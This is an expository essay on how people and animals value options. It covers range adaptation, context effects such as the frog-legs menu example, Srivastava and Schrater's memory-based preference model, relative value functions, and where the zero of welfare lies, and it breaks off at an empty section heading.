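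One explanation for such mistakes is range adaptation, in which people judge each outcome by its position between the worst and best outcomes in its context. A payment of 5 counts as one half if payments run from 0 to 10, but as one twentieth if they run from 0 to 100. This lets a limited number of neurons distinguish small differences within each context. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (2018), Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues concluded that range adaptation helps people learn but also leads to irrational preferences.

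Range adaptation also affects judgements that have nothing to do with reward. In *Adaptive coding occurs in object categorization*, people sorted images that blended a face with a house. They sorted the same images more accurately when the other images covered a narrow range of blends than when they covered a wide one. They adapted within blocks of about 80 images, so even brief experience of a context can have an effect.

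The mistakes may have an explanation other than rescaling. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* compares range adaptation with a model in which people add a reward of their own to the one the experimenter gives them. In one data set, range adaptation accounted for about 52% of participants and the internal-reward model for 45%. A model in which people learn the rewards without adjusting them accounted for none. The data are therefore strong evidence against an unadjusted scale but give little indication of what people use instead.

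### Learning more when more is needed

Participants in such experiments usually have no reason to expect a choice between items from different pairs. Juechems, Altun and colleagues (2022), in *Human value learning and representation reflects rational adaptation to task demands*, tested whether that expectation changes what people learn. Participants played consultants to a manufacturer of replica cars and antiques. They learned about six items in three pairs by clicking on them to see what they sold for, then advised on which to make. One group chose only within the pairs, while the other also chose between items from different pairs. Everyone then learned about six new items, again in pairs.

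The experimenters had picked the new items' average prices so that someone who remembered only relative values would make mistakes:

| Pair | Average price | Place in pair | Share of pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 250 | Worse | 0.47 |
| First | 280 | Better | 0.53 |
| Second | 300 | Worse | 0.48 |
| Second | 330 | Better | 0.52 |
| Third | 320 | Worse | 0.45 |
| Third | 390 | Better | 0.55 |

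A person who remembers only each item's place or share will prefer the 280 item to the 300 and 320 items. In a surprise test at the end, the group that had chosen only within pairs did prefer it. The group with experience of mixed pairs weakly preferred the more valuable items. The difference between the groups was clear for the 320 item but borderline for the 300 item. Across all fifteen pairs, the mixed-pairs group chose the more valuable item about 11 percentage points more often.

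This experiment's analysis included only 46 people and left out 14 who showed little sign of learning. Juechems and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 224 people, after preregistering their predictions and methods. In this version, according to their preprint, the items paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 in one pair, 0.4 and 0.7 in another, and 0.8 and 0.9 in the third. The group that had faced mixed pairs again chose better and gave value estimates closer to an absolute scale, though the effect was smaller.

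Not everyone followed the pattern. Many people who had chosen only within pairs still seemed to learn absolute values, and some who had faced mixed pairs learned relative ones. Both groups' estimates also carried some information about size, so people remembered more than which item was better. Juechems and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments may have found relative values because their participants needed nothing else.

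The results show that Glimcher's chooser can avoid her mistake if she knows what she will need to remember, but not that she has an inner scale of value. In the first experiment, the experimenters supplied a scale by displaying each price as a number, so a participant could remember that one replica sold for about 320 and another for about 280 without assigning either a value of her own.

### Absolute brightness and the speed of a choice

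Andrei Teodorescu, Rani Moran and Marius Usher looked for traces of absolute information in a task that didn't require any. Teodorescu, Moran and Usher (2015), in *Absolutely relative or relatively absolute*, showed students two flickering grey patches and asked them to pick the brighter one as quickly and accurately as possible. Brightness ran from 0 for the darkest the screen could show to 1 for the lightest. In some trials the experimenters raised both patches by the same amount, which kept the difference between them the same. In others they multiplied both by the same factor, which kept the ratio the same. These are the results of the first of their two experiments, with the average brightness of each flickering patch:

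| Trial | Brighter patch | Dimmer patch | Difference | Ratio | Time for correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.95 s | 86% |
| Same difference | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.87 s | 77% |
| Same ratio | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.33 | 0.83 s | 86% |

The students answered faster whenever both patches were brighter, even when the difference or the ratio between the patches was the same as in the baseline trials, so neither the difference nor the ratio alone can explain their speed. The brightness of the brighter patch can't explain it alone either. That patch was at 0.6 in both kinds of brightened trial, but the students were slower when the dimmer patch was closer to it. Teodorescu and colleagues conclude that a model of these choices has to combine absolute and relative information.

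The second experiment, with different students, gave the same pattern. The analysis of each experiment included only seven people, although each of them completed 1,200 trials. The speed of the answers is also weak evidence about value. Brightness is a physical quantity that the eye detects, and nobody has shown that people detect the worth of a beer in the same way. In one of the two explanations that fit the data, people still choose by the difference between the patches, but brighter patches make the signals in the brain noisier. Absolute brightness would then affect how quickly people choose, even though they don't compare it.

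### Whether the brain stores economic values

Recordings from the brain give mixed evidence for an absolute scale. The monkey neurons that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad studied responded to a food in the same way whatever the alternative was. But in an earlier study by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons in the same region, the orbitofrontal cortex, responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv say that most findings are relative in this way.

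Activity in other parts of the brain also depends on how an outcome compares with the alternatives. Vlaev and colleagues describe a study by Tobler and colleagues in which monkeys saw signals that predicted one of two amounts of juice. Dopamine neurons became more active for the larger amount and less active for the smaller, and the range of their activity stayed the same when the experimenters changed the range of amounts. In people, activity in the ventral striatum followed the rank of a sum of money among the possible outcomes, whether those outcomes were gains or losses.

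Hayden and Niv argue that the brain doesn't normally use economic values to choose. By economic value they mean a number that measures what something is worth in a common currency, so that one could compare an orange with an hour of free time. They point out that many things rise and fall with value, including attention and the vigour of a movement, so a neuron that seems to track value may be tracking one of those. Most experiments also offer only a few options, so a neuron that responds to one particular juice can look as if it responds to the best juice.

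On the alternative view, people and animals learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions give an animal 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. It may end up always taking the third action, with a tendency of 1 for that action and 0 for the others. It chooses perfectly, but nobody could tell from those tendencies that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. An animal that learned this way would make the same mistake as Palminteri's participants.

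This alternative still relies on value in some form. In the learning model that Hayden and Niv describe, one part of the system learns how much reward to expect in each situation, and the animal repeats actions that turn out better than expected. That comparison requires some measure of reward. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that adding up different kinds of reward presupposes a common currency, though not one with all the properties economists assume. So the animal may assign no value to each action and still need a scale for the rewards it learns from.

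Hayden and Niv also propose a test of whether neurons encode value on a scale with measurable distances. If they do, their response to two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should resemble their response to a single offer of 0.10 ml. The combination would have to be new to the animal, so that the animal couldn't have learned to recognise it as a separate option. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had done this. A positive result would be good evidence for distances in that context, but the experimenter would have to repeat the test with other options available to show that the distances were fixed.

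### No scale, or a scale that adjusts to the context

Evidence against a fixed scale isn't necessarily evidence that people use no scale. Vlaev and colleagues list as an open question what evidence could distinguish comparison with values from comparison without them. The drinker who remembers festival prices may count more comparisons in favour of a £5 beer, or she may assign that price a higher value after a festival. Both accounts can predict the same choices. A cycle in her preferences wouldn't settle the matter either, because values that change with the options on offer can also produce cycles.

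Juechems and colleagues show how a single formula could cover both fixed and adjusted values. It divides an item's value by 1 + *w* × (the total value of its pair), where *w* is a number from 0 to 1. When *w* is 0, the item keeps its own value. When *w* is 1, the result depends heavily on the other item in the pair. A person who expects to choose between items from different pairs could use a lower *w* than someone who doesn't. The experiments could not show whether people have one adjustable process of this kind or switch between two.

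Theories of adjustment differ on which features of the context matter, and experimenters can test these differences. Suppose a shopper compares a price of £5 with remembered prices of £3, £4, £6, £7 and £8, and then with £3, £3.50, £4, £4.50 and £8. Its position between the extremes is the same in both samples, so range adaptation predicts no change. But £5 is lower than three of the five prices in the first sample and only one in the second, so decision by sampling predicts that it will seem worse. Michael Birnbaum ran a similar test in 1992, varying the possible prices for a gamble while keeping the highest and lowest the same. People valued the gambles less when most of the prices were small.

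Range adaptation alone can't explain Birnbaum's result, but Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory can, and it still uses a scale. In this theory, a judgement depends both on an item's position between the extremes, which requires measurable distances, and on its rank among the other items. Birnbaum's result is therefore evidence that rank matters, but it doesn't show whether people also use distances.

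Even decision by sampling needs some order that doesn't change with the context. The drinker has to know that £5 is less than £6 and that one beer tastes better than another. She has to supply the order of the tastes herself, since arithmetic gives only the order of the prices. The theory needs no measurable distances, zero point or single ranking of whole drinks, because it assumes that she can rank drinks on one attribute at a time.

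## A model that learns preferences from past choices alone

Decision by sampling assumes that a drinker already knows which of two beers tastes better. *Rational inference of relative preferences* (Srivastava and Schrater, 2012) proposes a model that assumes less. In this model, a person infers what she wants now from her memories of what she chose before and in which context. She doesn't store a value for anything. *Learning What to Want* (Srivastava and Schrater, 2015) revises the model and argues that it can explain the main ways in which adding an option reverses a preference.

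### How the model works

Suppose a diner remembers all her restaurant meals. Each memory includes the context, the menu and whether a dish was acceptable (1) or not (0). If she has judged salmon ten times in modest restaurants and found it acceptable seven times, her estimate for salmon in that context is 0.7.

When she reads a new menu, she recalls contexts in which she saw similar ones. She averages each dish's acceptability across those contexts, giving more weight to contexts whose menus overlap more with the new one and to contexts she has met more often. The average is the dish's relative desirability, and she orders the dish with the highest. In symbols, the relative desirability of an option *x* is:

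*R*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*r*∣*x*, *c*) *p*(*x*∣*c*) *p*(*c*∣*o*) ÷ Σ *p*(*x*∣*c*) *p*(*c*∣*o*)

Both sums run over all the contexts *c* that she remembers, and *o* is the menu in front of her. The formula contains three probabilities:

- *p*(*r*∣*x*, *c*), the desirability probability, is the chance that *x* is acceptable in context *c*. For salmon in modest restaurants, it is 0.7.
- *p*(*x*∣*c*), the observation probability, is the chance of finding *x* on offer in context *c*.
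- *p*(*c*∣*o*), the context probability, is the chance of recalling context *c* on seeing menu *o*. It also represents how likely she thinks it is that she is in that context now.

Each context's weight is the observation probability times the context probability, and dividing the sum by the total weight gives an average. These averages produce one ranking for all contexts if her history meets certain conditions, but not in general.

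The model builds on Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's case-based decision theory, in which a person adds up the utilities of the results she got in past cases, weighting each case by its similarity to the present one. Srivastava and Schrater replace the utilities with a count of how often an option was acceptable, and also account for how common each context is.

In the 2012 version, the diner learned which single dish was best on each menu. In the 2015 version, she learned only which dishes were acceptable, and there could be several. Srivastava and Schrater made this change because people often choose something without thinking it better than the alternatives. They may take whatever is nearest, or do what someone asked.

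The two versions can lead to different choices. Suppose a restaurant's stew is always edible but never better than that, while its curry is superb nine times out of ten and inedible otherwise. With pointers, curry gets 0.9 and stew 0.1, so a diner orders curry. With acceptability, stew gets 1 and curry 0.9, so she orders stew. Relative desirability in the 2015 version therefore measures how reliably an option is good enough rather than how good it is.

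The revision also changes the model's data. Marking a dish as the best compares it with the others, but marking it as "acceptable" judges it on its own, just as the teacher's pass mark applies to each student separately. So the 2015 model has a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, which can vary with context. It has no single ranking and no zero that holds in every context, but it doesn't build preferences from comparisons alone.

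### Salmon, steak and frog legs

Srivastava and Schrater's main example comes from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. A diner orders salmon when the menu offers only salmon and steak. When the waiter mentions that the restaurant also has frog legs, she switches to steak, because she takes the frog legs as a sign that the chef is skilled enough to be trusted with a steak.

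Suppose she has found salmon acceptable 70% of the time in modest restaurants and steak 30% of the time, and that the figures are the other way round in good restaurants. The short menu makes her think only of modest restaurants, so salmon gets 0.7 and steak 0.3. The menu with frog legs makes her think of both kinds. If *p* is the chance that this restaurant is modest, the formula gives:

*R*(salmon) = 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*)

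*R*(steak) = 0.3*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*)

Steak scores higher than salmon whenever *p* is below one half. If she thinks the restaurant has an 80% chance of being good, steak scores 0.62 and salmon 0.38.

That leaves the question of how far the frog legs should change her mind about the restaurant. Srivastava and Schrater gave a rule for this in 2012. The match between a menu and a remembered context starts at 1 and falls by 1/*N* for every dish that is in one but not the other, where *N* is the number of dishes that exist. Here is what happens if there are four dishes, she has met both kinds of restaurant equally often, and we apply the rule to each menu separately:

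| Menu | Match with modest | Match with good | Chance that restaurant is good | Salmon | Steak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon, steak | 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Salmon, steak, frog legs | 0.75 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Her preference reverses narrowly. If she had been to modest restaurants twice as often as good ones, the chance that this one is good would be 0.4 even with frog legs on the menu, and she would stay with salmon. With twenty dishes instead of four, one extra dish lowers the match only to 0.95, so she switches only if she has been to the two kinds of restaurant almost equally often.

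This doesn't fit the story very well. If modest restaurants hardly ever serve frog legs, seeing them on the menu should convince even someone who rarely eats anywhere good that this one is good. Srivastava and Schrater set a parameter in the 2012 rule at 1, and a larger value would help by making each mismatch count for more. But the model gets the right answer only when the rule for recalling contexts reflects how much each dish reveals about a restaurant.

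### Other effects of adding an option

Experiments on consumer choice have found three other well-known kinds of preference reversal. Srivastava and Schrater explain all of them as variants of the frog legs example. The numbers below are illustrative, with the remembered contexts weighted equally.

In the attraction effect, a shopper can't decide between a light camera and a cheap one. The shop adds a third camera that resembles the light one but is clearly worse, and she then prefers the light one. In the model, she remembers one context in which the light and cheap cameras were equally acceptable, at 0.5 each, and another in which the light camera got 0.9 and the inferior one 0.1. The light camera's average is therefore 0.7, while the cheap one's stays at 0.5.

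In the similarity effect, she slightly prefers the light camera to the cheap one at first, say by 0.6 to 0.4. The shop adds another light camera that is about as good, and she switches to the cheap one. Srivastava and Schrater attribute the switch to her having no history of choosing the new camera. The new camera brings to mind a context in which she has no record of finding the first light camera acceptable, so the first light camera's average falls to 0.3. The cheap camera wasn't part of that context, so its average stays at 0.4.

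In the compromise effect, a shopper prefers a basic camera to a mid-range one, but the mid-range camera becomes her favourite when the shop adds an expensive model. The 2015 paper assumes that the mid-range camera scored lower than the basic camera in one context and lower than the expensive camera in another. If the scores were 0.6 and 0.4 both times, and a camera scores 0 in a context where it was missing, the basic and expensive cameras each average 0.3. The mid-range camera averages 0.4 because it was the only one in both contexts, so it can still be the shopper's favourite.

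But the similarity effect needs a different treatment of missing options. If the cheap camera also scored 0 where it was missing, its average would be 0.2 and the light camera would stay ahead. With preferences of 0.6 to 0.4 and equal weights, no single rule for missing options produces both effects. With weaker preferences of 0.55 to 0.45, both effects appear if an absence counts 40% as much as an unacceptable result. This agrees with Srivastava and Schrater's remark that their model can't reverse very strong preferences. They add that people don't normally reverse those either.

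The assumptions about past comparisons matter even more than the formula. To explain the compromise effect, Srivastava and Schrater assumed in 2012 that the mid-range camera did well against the newcomer, but in 2015 they assumed that it did badly. In the later paper they acknowledge that such background assumptions produce the effects, and they call the theory "a formal container" for combining the evidence. A participant in an attraction-effect experiment may never have seen the light camera beside the inferior one. She can tell that the inferior one is worse by looking at it, but then she is comparing the cameras' features rather than remembering past choices.

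In one experiment that Srivastava and Schrater cite, the participants did acquire the necessary history. Egan and colleagues offered children stickers, and capuchin monkeys M&M's, to find three colours that each child or monkey liked equally. A child who chose green over red then became more likely to choose blue over red. Egan and colleagues attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that conflict with one's actions. In Srivastava and Schrater's model, it happens simply because red has been passed over before. Both explanations depend on the child having liked the colours exactly equally at first. A child who had always liked red slightly less would also choose green over red and then blue over red, without learning anything from her first choice.

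Srivastava and Schrater extend their account of similarity to choice overload, in which people are less likely to buy anything when there are more products to choose from. They predict that a large range will not put off shoppers who already strongly prefer a few of the products. An experimenter could test this by asking shoppers about their favourites and then varying the number of products on offer.

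### Prices and sums of money

A model that remembers options only by name has trouble with money. A 10% chance of $20 and a 10% chance of $20,000 would both be just "the gamble", and a person choosing between the gamble and a certain $1 would treat them alike. Srivastava, Vul and Schrater, in *Magnitude-sensitive preference formation*, addressed this problem in 2014 by adding the amounts to what a person remembers. The desirability of an item becomes:

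*R*(*x*) = ΣΣ *p*(*r*∣*x*, *m*, *c*) *p*(*x*∣*m*) *p*(*m*∣*c*) *p*(*c*) ÷ ΣΣ *p*(*x*∣*m*) *p*(*m*∣*c*) *p*(*c*)

The sums now run over amounts of money *m* as well as contexts. The first probability is the chance that she prefers the item when comparing it with amount *m* in context *c*. The others are the chance of seeing the item with that amount, the chance of seeing the amount in that context, and how common the context is. Srivastava and colleagues assume that people group similar experiences into one context, to keep the number of memories manageable.

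Srivastava and colleagues also assume that people prefer more money to less. The formula alone doesn't require this, since an infant, they point out, might prefer a $1 bill to a $100 bill because of the picture. If this assumption holds and the person has seen every possible amount, the desirability of a sum of money is the share of the amounts she encounters that are no larger than it. This is essentially decision by sampling, and desirability again rises more slowly as the sums get larger. They note that the resulting curve works as an ordinary utility function for money.

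The extension therefore includes a fixed ranking, at least for money, because a larger sum is better in every context. The difference in value between two sums can change, because it depends on the amounts a person has encountered. Srivastava and colleagues simulated people of different wealth, set a different upper limit on the sums each would see, and obtained a differently curved utility function for each.

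They also compared the model with data from 35 choices between a gamble and a certain sum, each made by between 70 and 100 people. In 34 cases, the predicted share of people who would gamble was within one standard deviation of the real share. However, they had fitted the utility curve for money and a 25% rate of random choice to the data, and had taken a formula for how people misjudge probabilities from earlier work. They then calculated expected utility in the usual way. The fit shows that a utility function of this shape can describe the choices, but it is weak evidence that people learned the function from the amounts they had seen.

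The model's more unusual predictions concern prices. Srivastava and colleagues expect people to hesitate over a MacBook that costs $100 because they have never seen one at that price. They give the same explanation for why some luxury goods become less popular when they get cheaper. But in a footnote about the MacBook, they give a different explanation, that the buyer will think something is wrong with it. A buyer with a stable desire for a working laptop would also hesitate if the price made her suspect that this one was broken or stolen.

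### Can a utility function take the context into account?

Srivastava and Schrater argued in 2012 that utility can't depend on context. Suppose a function *u*(*x*, *c*) gives a number to option *x* in context *c*. If it ranked the options the same way in every context, a simpler function *u*(*x*) would do as well. So context matters only if it reverses the ranking of some pair of options, for example by putting salmon above steak in one context and below it in another.

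The argument is correct up to this point. Srivastava and Schrater then say that a context is only a collection of other options, so an option together with its context is a set of options. They equate the utility of that set with the utility of the set of all options. This makes every context the same, and no fixed function can put salmon both above and below steak in the same context. They conclude that a utility function of option and context is impossible.

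The mistake is to merge the option with its menu. Choosing salmon from a menu of salmon and steak involves the same two dishes as choosing steak from it, but they are different choices. If utility depended only on the set of dishes, both choices would have the same utility, and nobody could prefer either. Once we keep the dish separate from the menu, it's easy to write down a function of the kind they call impossible:

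| | Menu of salmon and steak | Menu with frog legs added |
|---|---|---|
| Salmon | 0.7 | 0.38 |
| Steak | 0.3 | 0.62 |

These numbers are the relative desirabilities of the diner who thinks there is an 80% chance that the restaurant with frog legs is good. For any given history, Srivastava and Schrater's formula is itself a function of the option and the menu. Their argument rules out only a fixed value for each dish across all menus, and even that assumes "steak" means the same outcome on both menus.

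### Fixed values and an unknown chef

Luce and Raiffa didn't think the diner's values had changed. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) explain in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* that the diner wants steak only if the restaurant can cook it properly, and he knows from experience that only good restaurants serve frog legs and snails. We can represent this with fixed utilities. Suppose a well-cooked steak is worth 1, salmon 0.6 and a burnt steak 0, and that a good chef never burns a steak while a bad one always does.

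With the short menu, the diner thinks there is a 30% chance that the chef is good. Steak has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so she orders salmon. When she sees frog legs on the menu, she raises her estimate to 80%. The expected utility of steak rises to 0.8, so she orders it instead. She ranks the three outcomes the same way throughout and changes only her estimate of which one she would get by ordering steak.

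Srivastava and Schrater claimed in 2012 that no assignment of absolute utilities to the dishes could account for the diner's behaviour. This is true if the utilities are assigned to the names on the menu, but not if they are assigned to the food she is actually served, and the standard theory predicts her switch. The frog legs example therefore shows that a single ranking of the names on a menu can fail, but it is poor evidence against an absolute scale.

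The 2015 model can also be read as an expected utility model with only two levels of value. If an acceptable result is worth 1 and an unacceptable one 0, the chance that steak is acceptable is its expected utility. Srivastava and Schrater don't interpret acceptability as pleasure, however. The chef example needs a third level for salmon, because salmon is better than a burnt steak and worse than a good one. With only two levels, if salmon were always acceptable, the diner would never prefer steak, and would be indifferent only if she were certain that the chef was good.

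An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by giving the diner information without changing the menu. If a friend tells her that the chef trained at a famous restaurant, a diner with fixed values should order steak even when the menu lists only salmon and steak. In the version of the model that recalls contexts only by comparing menus, she should still order salmon. Srivastava and Schrater accept that other features of a context could affect what she recalls. If the model included them, their diner would also choose steak, and this test would no longer distinguish between the explanations.

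Another test is to take the frog legs off the menu again. The online discussion *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* gives an example with bets. Someone choosing between a £10 bet that 1 + 1 = 2 and a £30 bet that the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1 will probably take the £10 bet, because the factor could end in any of four digits. She is then offered a third option, a £20 bet that 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173. If she finds this equation plausible, she should take the £30 bet, since 71 ends in 1. One commenter points out that she would still take it if the third bet were withdrawn, because she can't unlearn the factorisation.

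Srivastava and Schrater predict the opposite, that people will return to their original choice when they see the original two options again. They say this prediction distinguishes their model from theories in which a longer menu reveals more about an option's stable value. As support, they cite repeated demonstrations of context effects in laboratories and markets. But both kinds of theory allow an effect to recur with new people or new products. The decisive experiment would show the same person two options, then three, then the original two.

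This prediction doesn't fit the frog legs example. If the waiter says that the frog legs have run out, the chef is still as good as before, and a sensible diner will keep her order of steak. Returning to salmon would make sense only in a different restaurant with the short menu, and there a diner with fixed values would choose salmon too. The example Srivastava and Schrater use to introduce their model therefore supports the rival explanation on the point where they say the theories differ.

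But learning can't explain every reversal. Luce and Raiffa also described an arbitrator who settles a dispute between two people by considering how far each falls short of the most she could have got. Suppose the two can divide 10 units of utility in any way, and he gives them 5 each, so that each falls short by 5. Then a new rule prevents the first person from getting more than 5. An equal split is still possible, but it would give the first person the most she could get and leave the second 5 short. An arbitrator who wants equal shortfalls will now give them 2.5 and 7.5.

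The arbitrator has learned nothing about what 5 units are worth to either person. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore distinguish information that depends on the menu from criteria that depend on it. We can describe a well-cooked steak without mentioning the rest of the menu, but to say what the arbitrator wants, we have to mention the other possible settlements. Sen's guest, who won't take the last apple, also has a criterion that depends on the menu. Fixed values for the settlements or the fruit won't explain these choices unless each option's description includes the menu.

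Context effects also occur in other species. Srivastava and Schrater mention an attraction effect in hummingbirds and a compromise effect in a slime mould. Neither organism is likely to reason about what a menu implies about the chef or which choice would be polite, so these findings count against explaining every context effect as a reasoned response to the available options. But they also don't show that either organism averages its memories of past contexts.

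### Describing options by their context

A defender of a single ranking can include the menu in the description of an option, as in "pie when there is crème caramel". Bhattacharyya and colleagues make this more precise by pairing each option with the menu it comes from, then asking whether two pairs differ in a way that matters to the chooser. For the polite guest, taking an apple from a basket of two is the same as taking one from a basket of three, but taking the only apple is different. We can therefore use the guest's rule to decide when we may treat an apple as a new option.

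With these descriptions, the guest's choices can satisfy the usual conditions for a single ranking. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think Sen's main point still holds, because we had to know about the guest's manners before we could choose the right descriptions. Another guest might apply the rule only to apples, or leave the last mango only when older people are at the table. Her choices would need different descriptions, and we couldn't tell in advance which ones to use by checking whether her choices are consistent.

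Without a rule of this kind, we again risk being able to fit some ranking to any behaviour. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, suggest measuring this risk by letting a person use different rankings for different menus and counting the fewest rankings that fit all her choices. The fewer rankings an explanation uses, the more informative it is.

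Luce and Raiffa's diner needs only two rankings, one for menus with frog legs and one for menus without, however many other dishes there are. In general, *N* − 1 rankings are enough to fit any pattern of choices among *N* options, so nine rankings would fit anyone's choices among ten dishes. Kalai and colleagues also prove that almost every possible pattern needs all *N* − 1 once *N* is large, so it is informative that two are enough for the diner.

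Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the number of rankings isn't a perfect guide. If someone always takes the second-largest slice of cake, we need three rankings to explain her choices when there are eight slices to choose from and ten when there are a thousand. Yet her behaviour has a simple explanation: she would like a big slice but doesn't want to look greedy. Two rankings can also be a poor explanation if we can't say when someone uses each one. We can for the diner, who changes ranking exactly when frog legs are on the menu.

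The same danger applies to Srivastava and Schrater's model. A researcher who can decide afterwards which contexts the diner had in mind, and what she remembers from them, can make the average favour almost any dish. In 2014 Srivastava and colleagues asked what they could learn from the model that they hadn't put into it. They answered that a person who prefers one option to another in a particular context will continue to do so in that context. They added that this constrains her choices only if the context can be identified, and that the demonstrations in the 2012 paper had assumed which context each menu belonged to.

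The model also requires a lot of memory. Someone choosing a route to work for the 2,000th time would have to consult 1,999 earlier trips, so familiar choices should take more effort than new ones. Srivastava and Schrater accept that the opposite is true and suggest that people recall only a sample of their experiences. That is plausible, but without a separate theory of which experiences people recall, the researcher has one more thing to choose after the fact.

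Srivastava and Schrater hope that records from online shops will make the contexts easier to observe. These records could show which products a customer saw together and which she bought. A researcher could define each context by the products on the page, estimate the probabilities from one year's purchases and use them to predict the next year's. Comparing these predictions with those from one fixed ranking of the products would test whether the memories of separate contexts improve the predictions.

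## Models with no shared unit, zero or axis

An online shop's records could show whether one ranking predicts its customers' purchases, but a ranking is only one part of an absolute scale. Other models have an order of some kind but lack another part of the scale. Relative value functions have no common unit. A model of animal welfare based on Einstein's theory of special relativity has no fixed zero. The decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker has no fixed axis, because it lets us redraw the line between how probable something is and how much it is worth.

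### A table of ratios instead of a unit

People comparing very different things, such as medical treatments, charities and research papers, usually look for a unit that can measure all of them. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life in full health. But a common unit can make an easy comparison look hard. Suppose an analyst has little idea how much health money buys, and estimates that $1 is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life to an average person. Her estimate for $5 is then between 0.005 and 500 minutes. A reader who sees only these two ranges could conclude that $1 has about a one-in-three chance of being worth more than $5.

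The analyst knows that $5 is worth about five times as much as $1, whatever $1 turns out to be worth, because the same unknown affects both. Separate ranges for the two values leave out this connection. Dividing one range by the other as if they were unrelated wrongly puts the value of $5 at anywhere from 0.0015 to 17,000 times that of $1.

A relative value function avoids this by storing the comparison itself. It is a short computer program that takes two items and returns the ratio of their values, with a range where the analyst is unsure. In this table, each entry is the value of the item in the row divided by the value of the item in the column:

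| | $1 | $5 | Avoiding a 0.001% risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 0.20 to 0.21 | 0.0001 to 0.1 |
| $5 | 4.8 to 5 | 1 | 0.0005 to 0.5 |
| Avoiding a 0.001% risk of death | 10 to 10,000 | 2 to 2,100 | 1 |

The analyst supplied only the two ranges in the first column, and the program calculated the rest. She thinks a fifth dollar does slightly less good than the first, so $5 is worth a little less than five times $1. She is very unsure how many dollars avoiding the risk is worth, so the ranges in the last row and column are wide, but this doesn't affect the comparison between $5 and $1.

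The ratios have to multiply consistently. If $5 is worth 4.9 times $1, and avoiding the risk is worth 100 times $5, then avoiding the risk must be worth 490 times $1. People who fill in a table by hand can easily break this rule. Someone might say that an apple is worth five cherries, a banana is worth five cherries, and an apple is worth two bananas. The first two answers imply that an apple is worth one banana, which contradicts the third.

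When the entries are ranges, we have to run the check on one possibility at a time. Multiplying the range for $5 against the risk by the range for the risk against $1 gives about 0.005 to 5,000, when the answer should be 4.8 to 5. The low end of the first range belongs with the high end of the second, since both apply when avoiding the risk is worth a lot. The program keeps track of which values belong together, but the printed table doesn't show this.

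If the ratios in the table are consistent, any one column is enough to work out the others. We could then choose $1 as the unit and give every item its own value. A consistent table is therefore still a scale, just as a list of how many times longer one plank is than another contains a scale of length before anyone has chosen inches or centimetres. Supporters of relative value functions accept this. They recommend the format because it keeps information about how estimates are connected and lets an analyst start work before finding a good unit.

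A looser version would let each column of the table have its own context, which departs further from an absolute scale. Someone working out how many dollars a child's life is worth may be thinking of a donor's budget, while someone working out how many lives $10 million is worth may be thinking of a hospital's. The two answers then needn't be reciprocals, so the table can fail the check without anyone having made a mistake. No single list of values could replace such a table, but the table would be informative only if the analyst stated in advance which context each column assumed.

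### The zero behind the ratios

Ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a fixed zero. Standard utility theory doesn't fix one, so the ratio of beer's utility to tea's changed from one of our drinker's utility functions to the next. The analyst has to decide what counts as worth nothing before saying that one thing is worth five times as much as another.

In practice, her zero is whatever would have happened otherwise. The value of $5 is the difference between receiving it and receiving nothing. If the person would have received 50 cents anyway, then $1 is a gain of 50 cents and $5 is a gain of $4.50, so receiving $5 is worth 9 times as much as receiving $1 if each cent is worth the same. Nobody can value electing a presidential candidate without saying who would have won instead. The zero in a table of ratios therefore depends on the context, and it doesn't have to be a boundary between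 good and bad.

We can't rank the items from the table without knowing which are above zero. Suppose two people agree that one cultivated-meat project has three times the effect of another. The first person thinks both projects do good, while the second thinks both do harm because of their effects on insects. Both people write 3 in the table, but the first prefers the project with the larger effect and the second prefers the other. An analyst can avoid this ambiguity by recording a pair of values, 3 and 1 or −3 and −1, and allowing them to be rescaled only by the same positive factor. The values then have an explicit zero but no shared unit.

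### When is a life worth living?

A farmer choosing between two barns for the same hens needs to know only which barn is better for them. If he is deciding whether to breed hens at all, one of his options has no hens, so ranking the barns isn't enough. He also needs to know whether a hen in the better barn has a life worth living, meaning a life that is better for her than not existing. A life has zero welfare when it is neither better nor worse than not existing.

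Moving the zero can even change the order of two options when they contain different numbers of animals. Suppose the farmer can keep 100 hens with a welfare of 3 each or 50 hens with a welfare of 5 each, and we judge each option by its total. The totals are 300 and 250, so the larger flock is better. If the zero was really four points higher, each hen's welfare is −1 in the larger flock and 1 in the smaller, so the totals are −100 and 50 and the smaller flock is better. Adding a constant to the drinker's utilities never changed their order because each drink received the constant once, whereas here the larger flock's total receives it 100 times and the smaller flock's 50 times.

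People may be able to find their own zero with a thought experiment. A woman imagines that her welfare falls while her behaviour stays exactly the same, so that nobody notices and nobody else is affected. She then imagines behaving in the same way with no conscious experience at all. Her zero is the level her welfare has reached when she becomes indifferent between the two cases.

Animals can't perform this thought experiment. A hen may have a zero that she can't report, or there may be no fact about where it is. We might still be able to tell that she is happier in one barn than in another.

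### Welfare and the light cone

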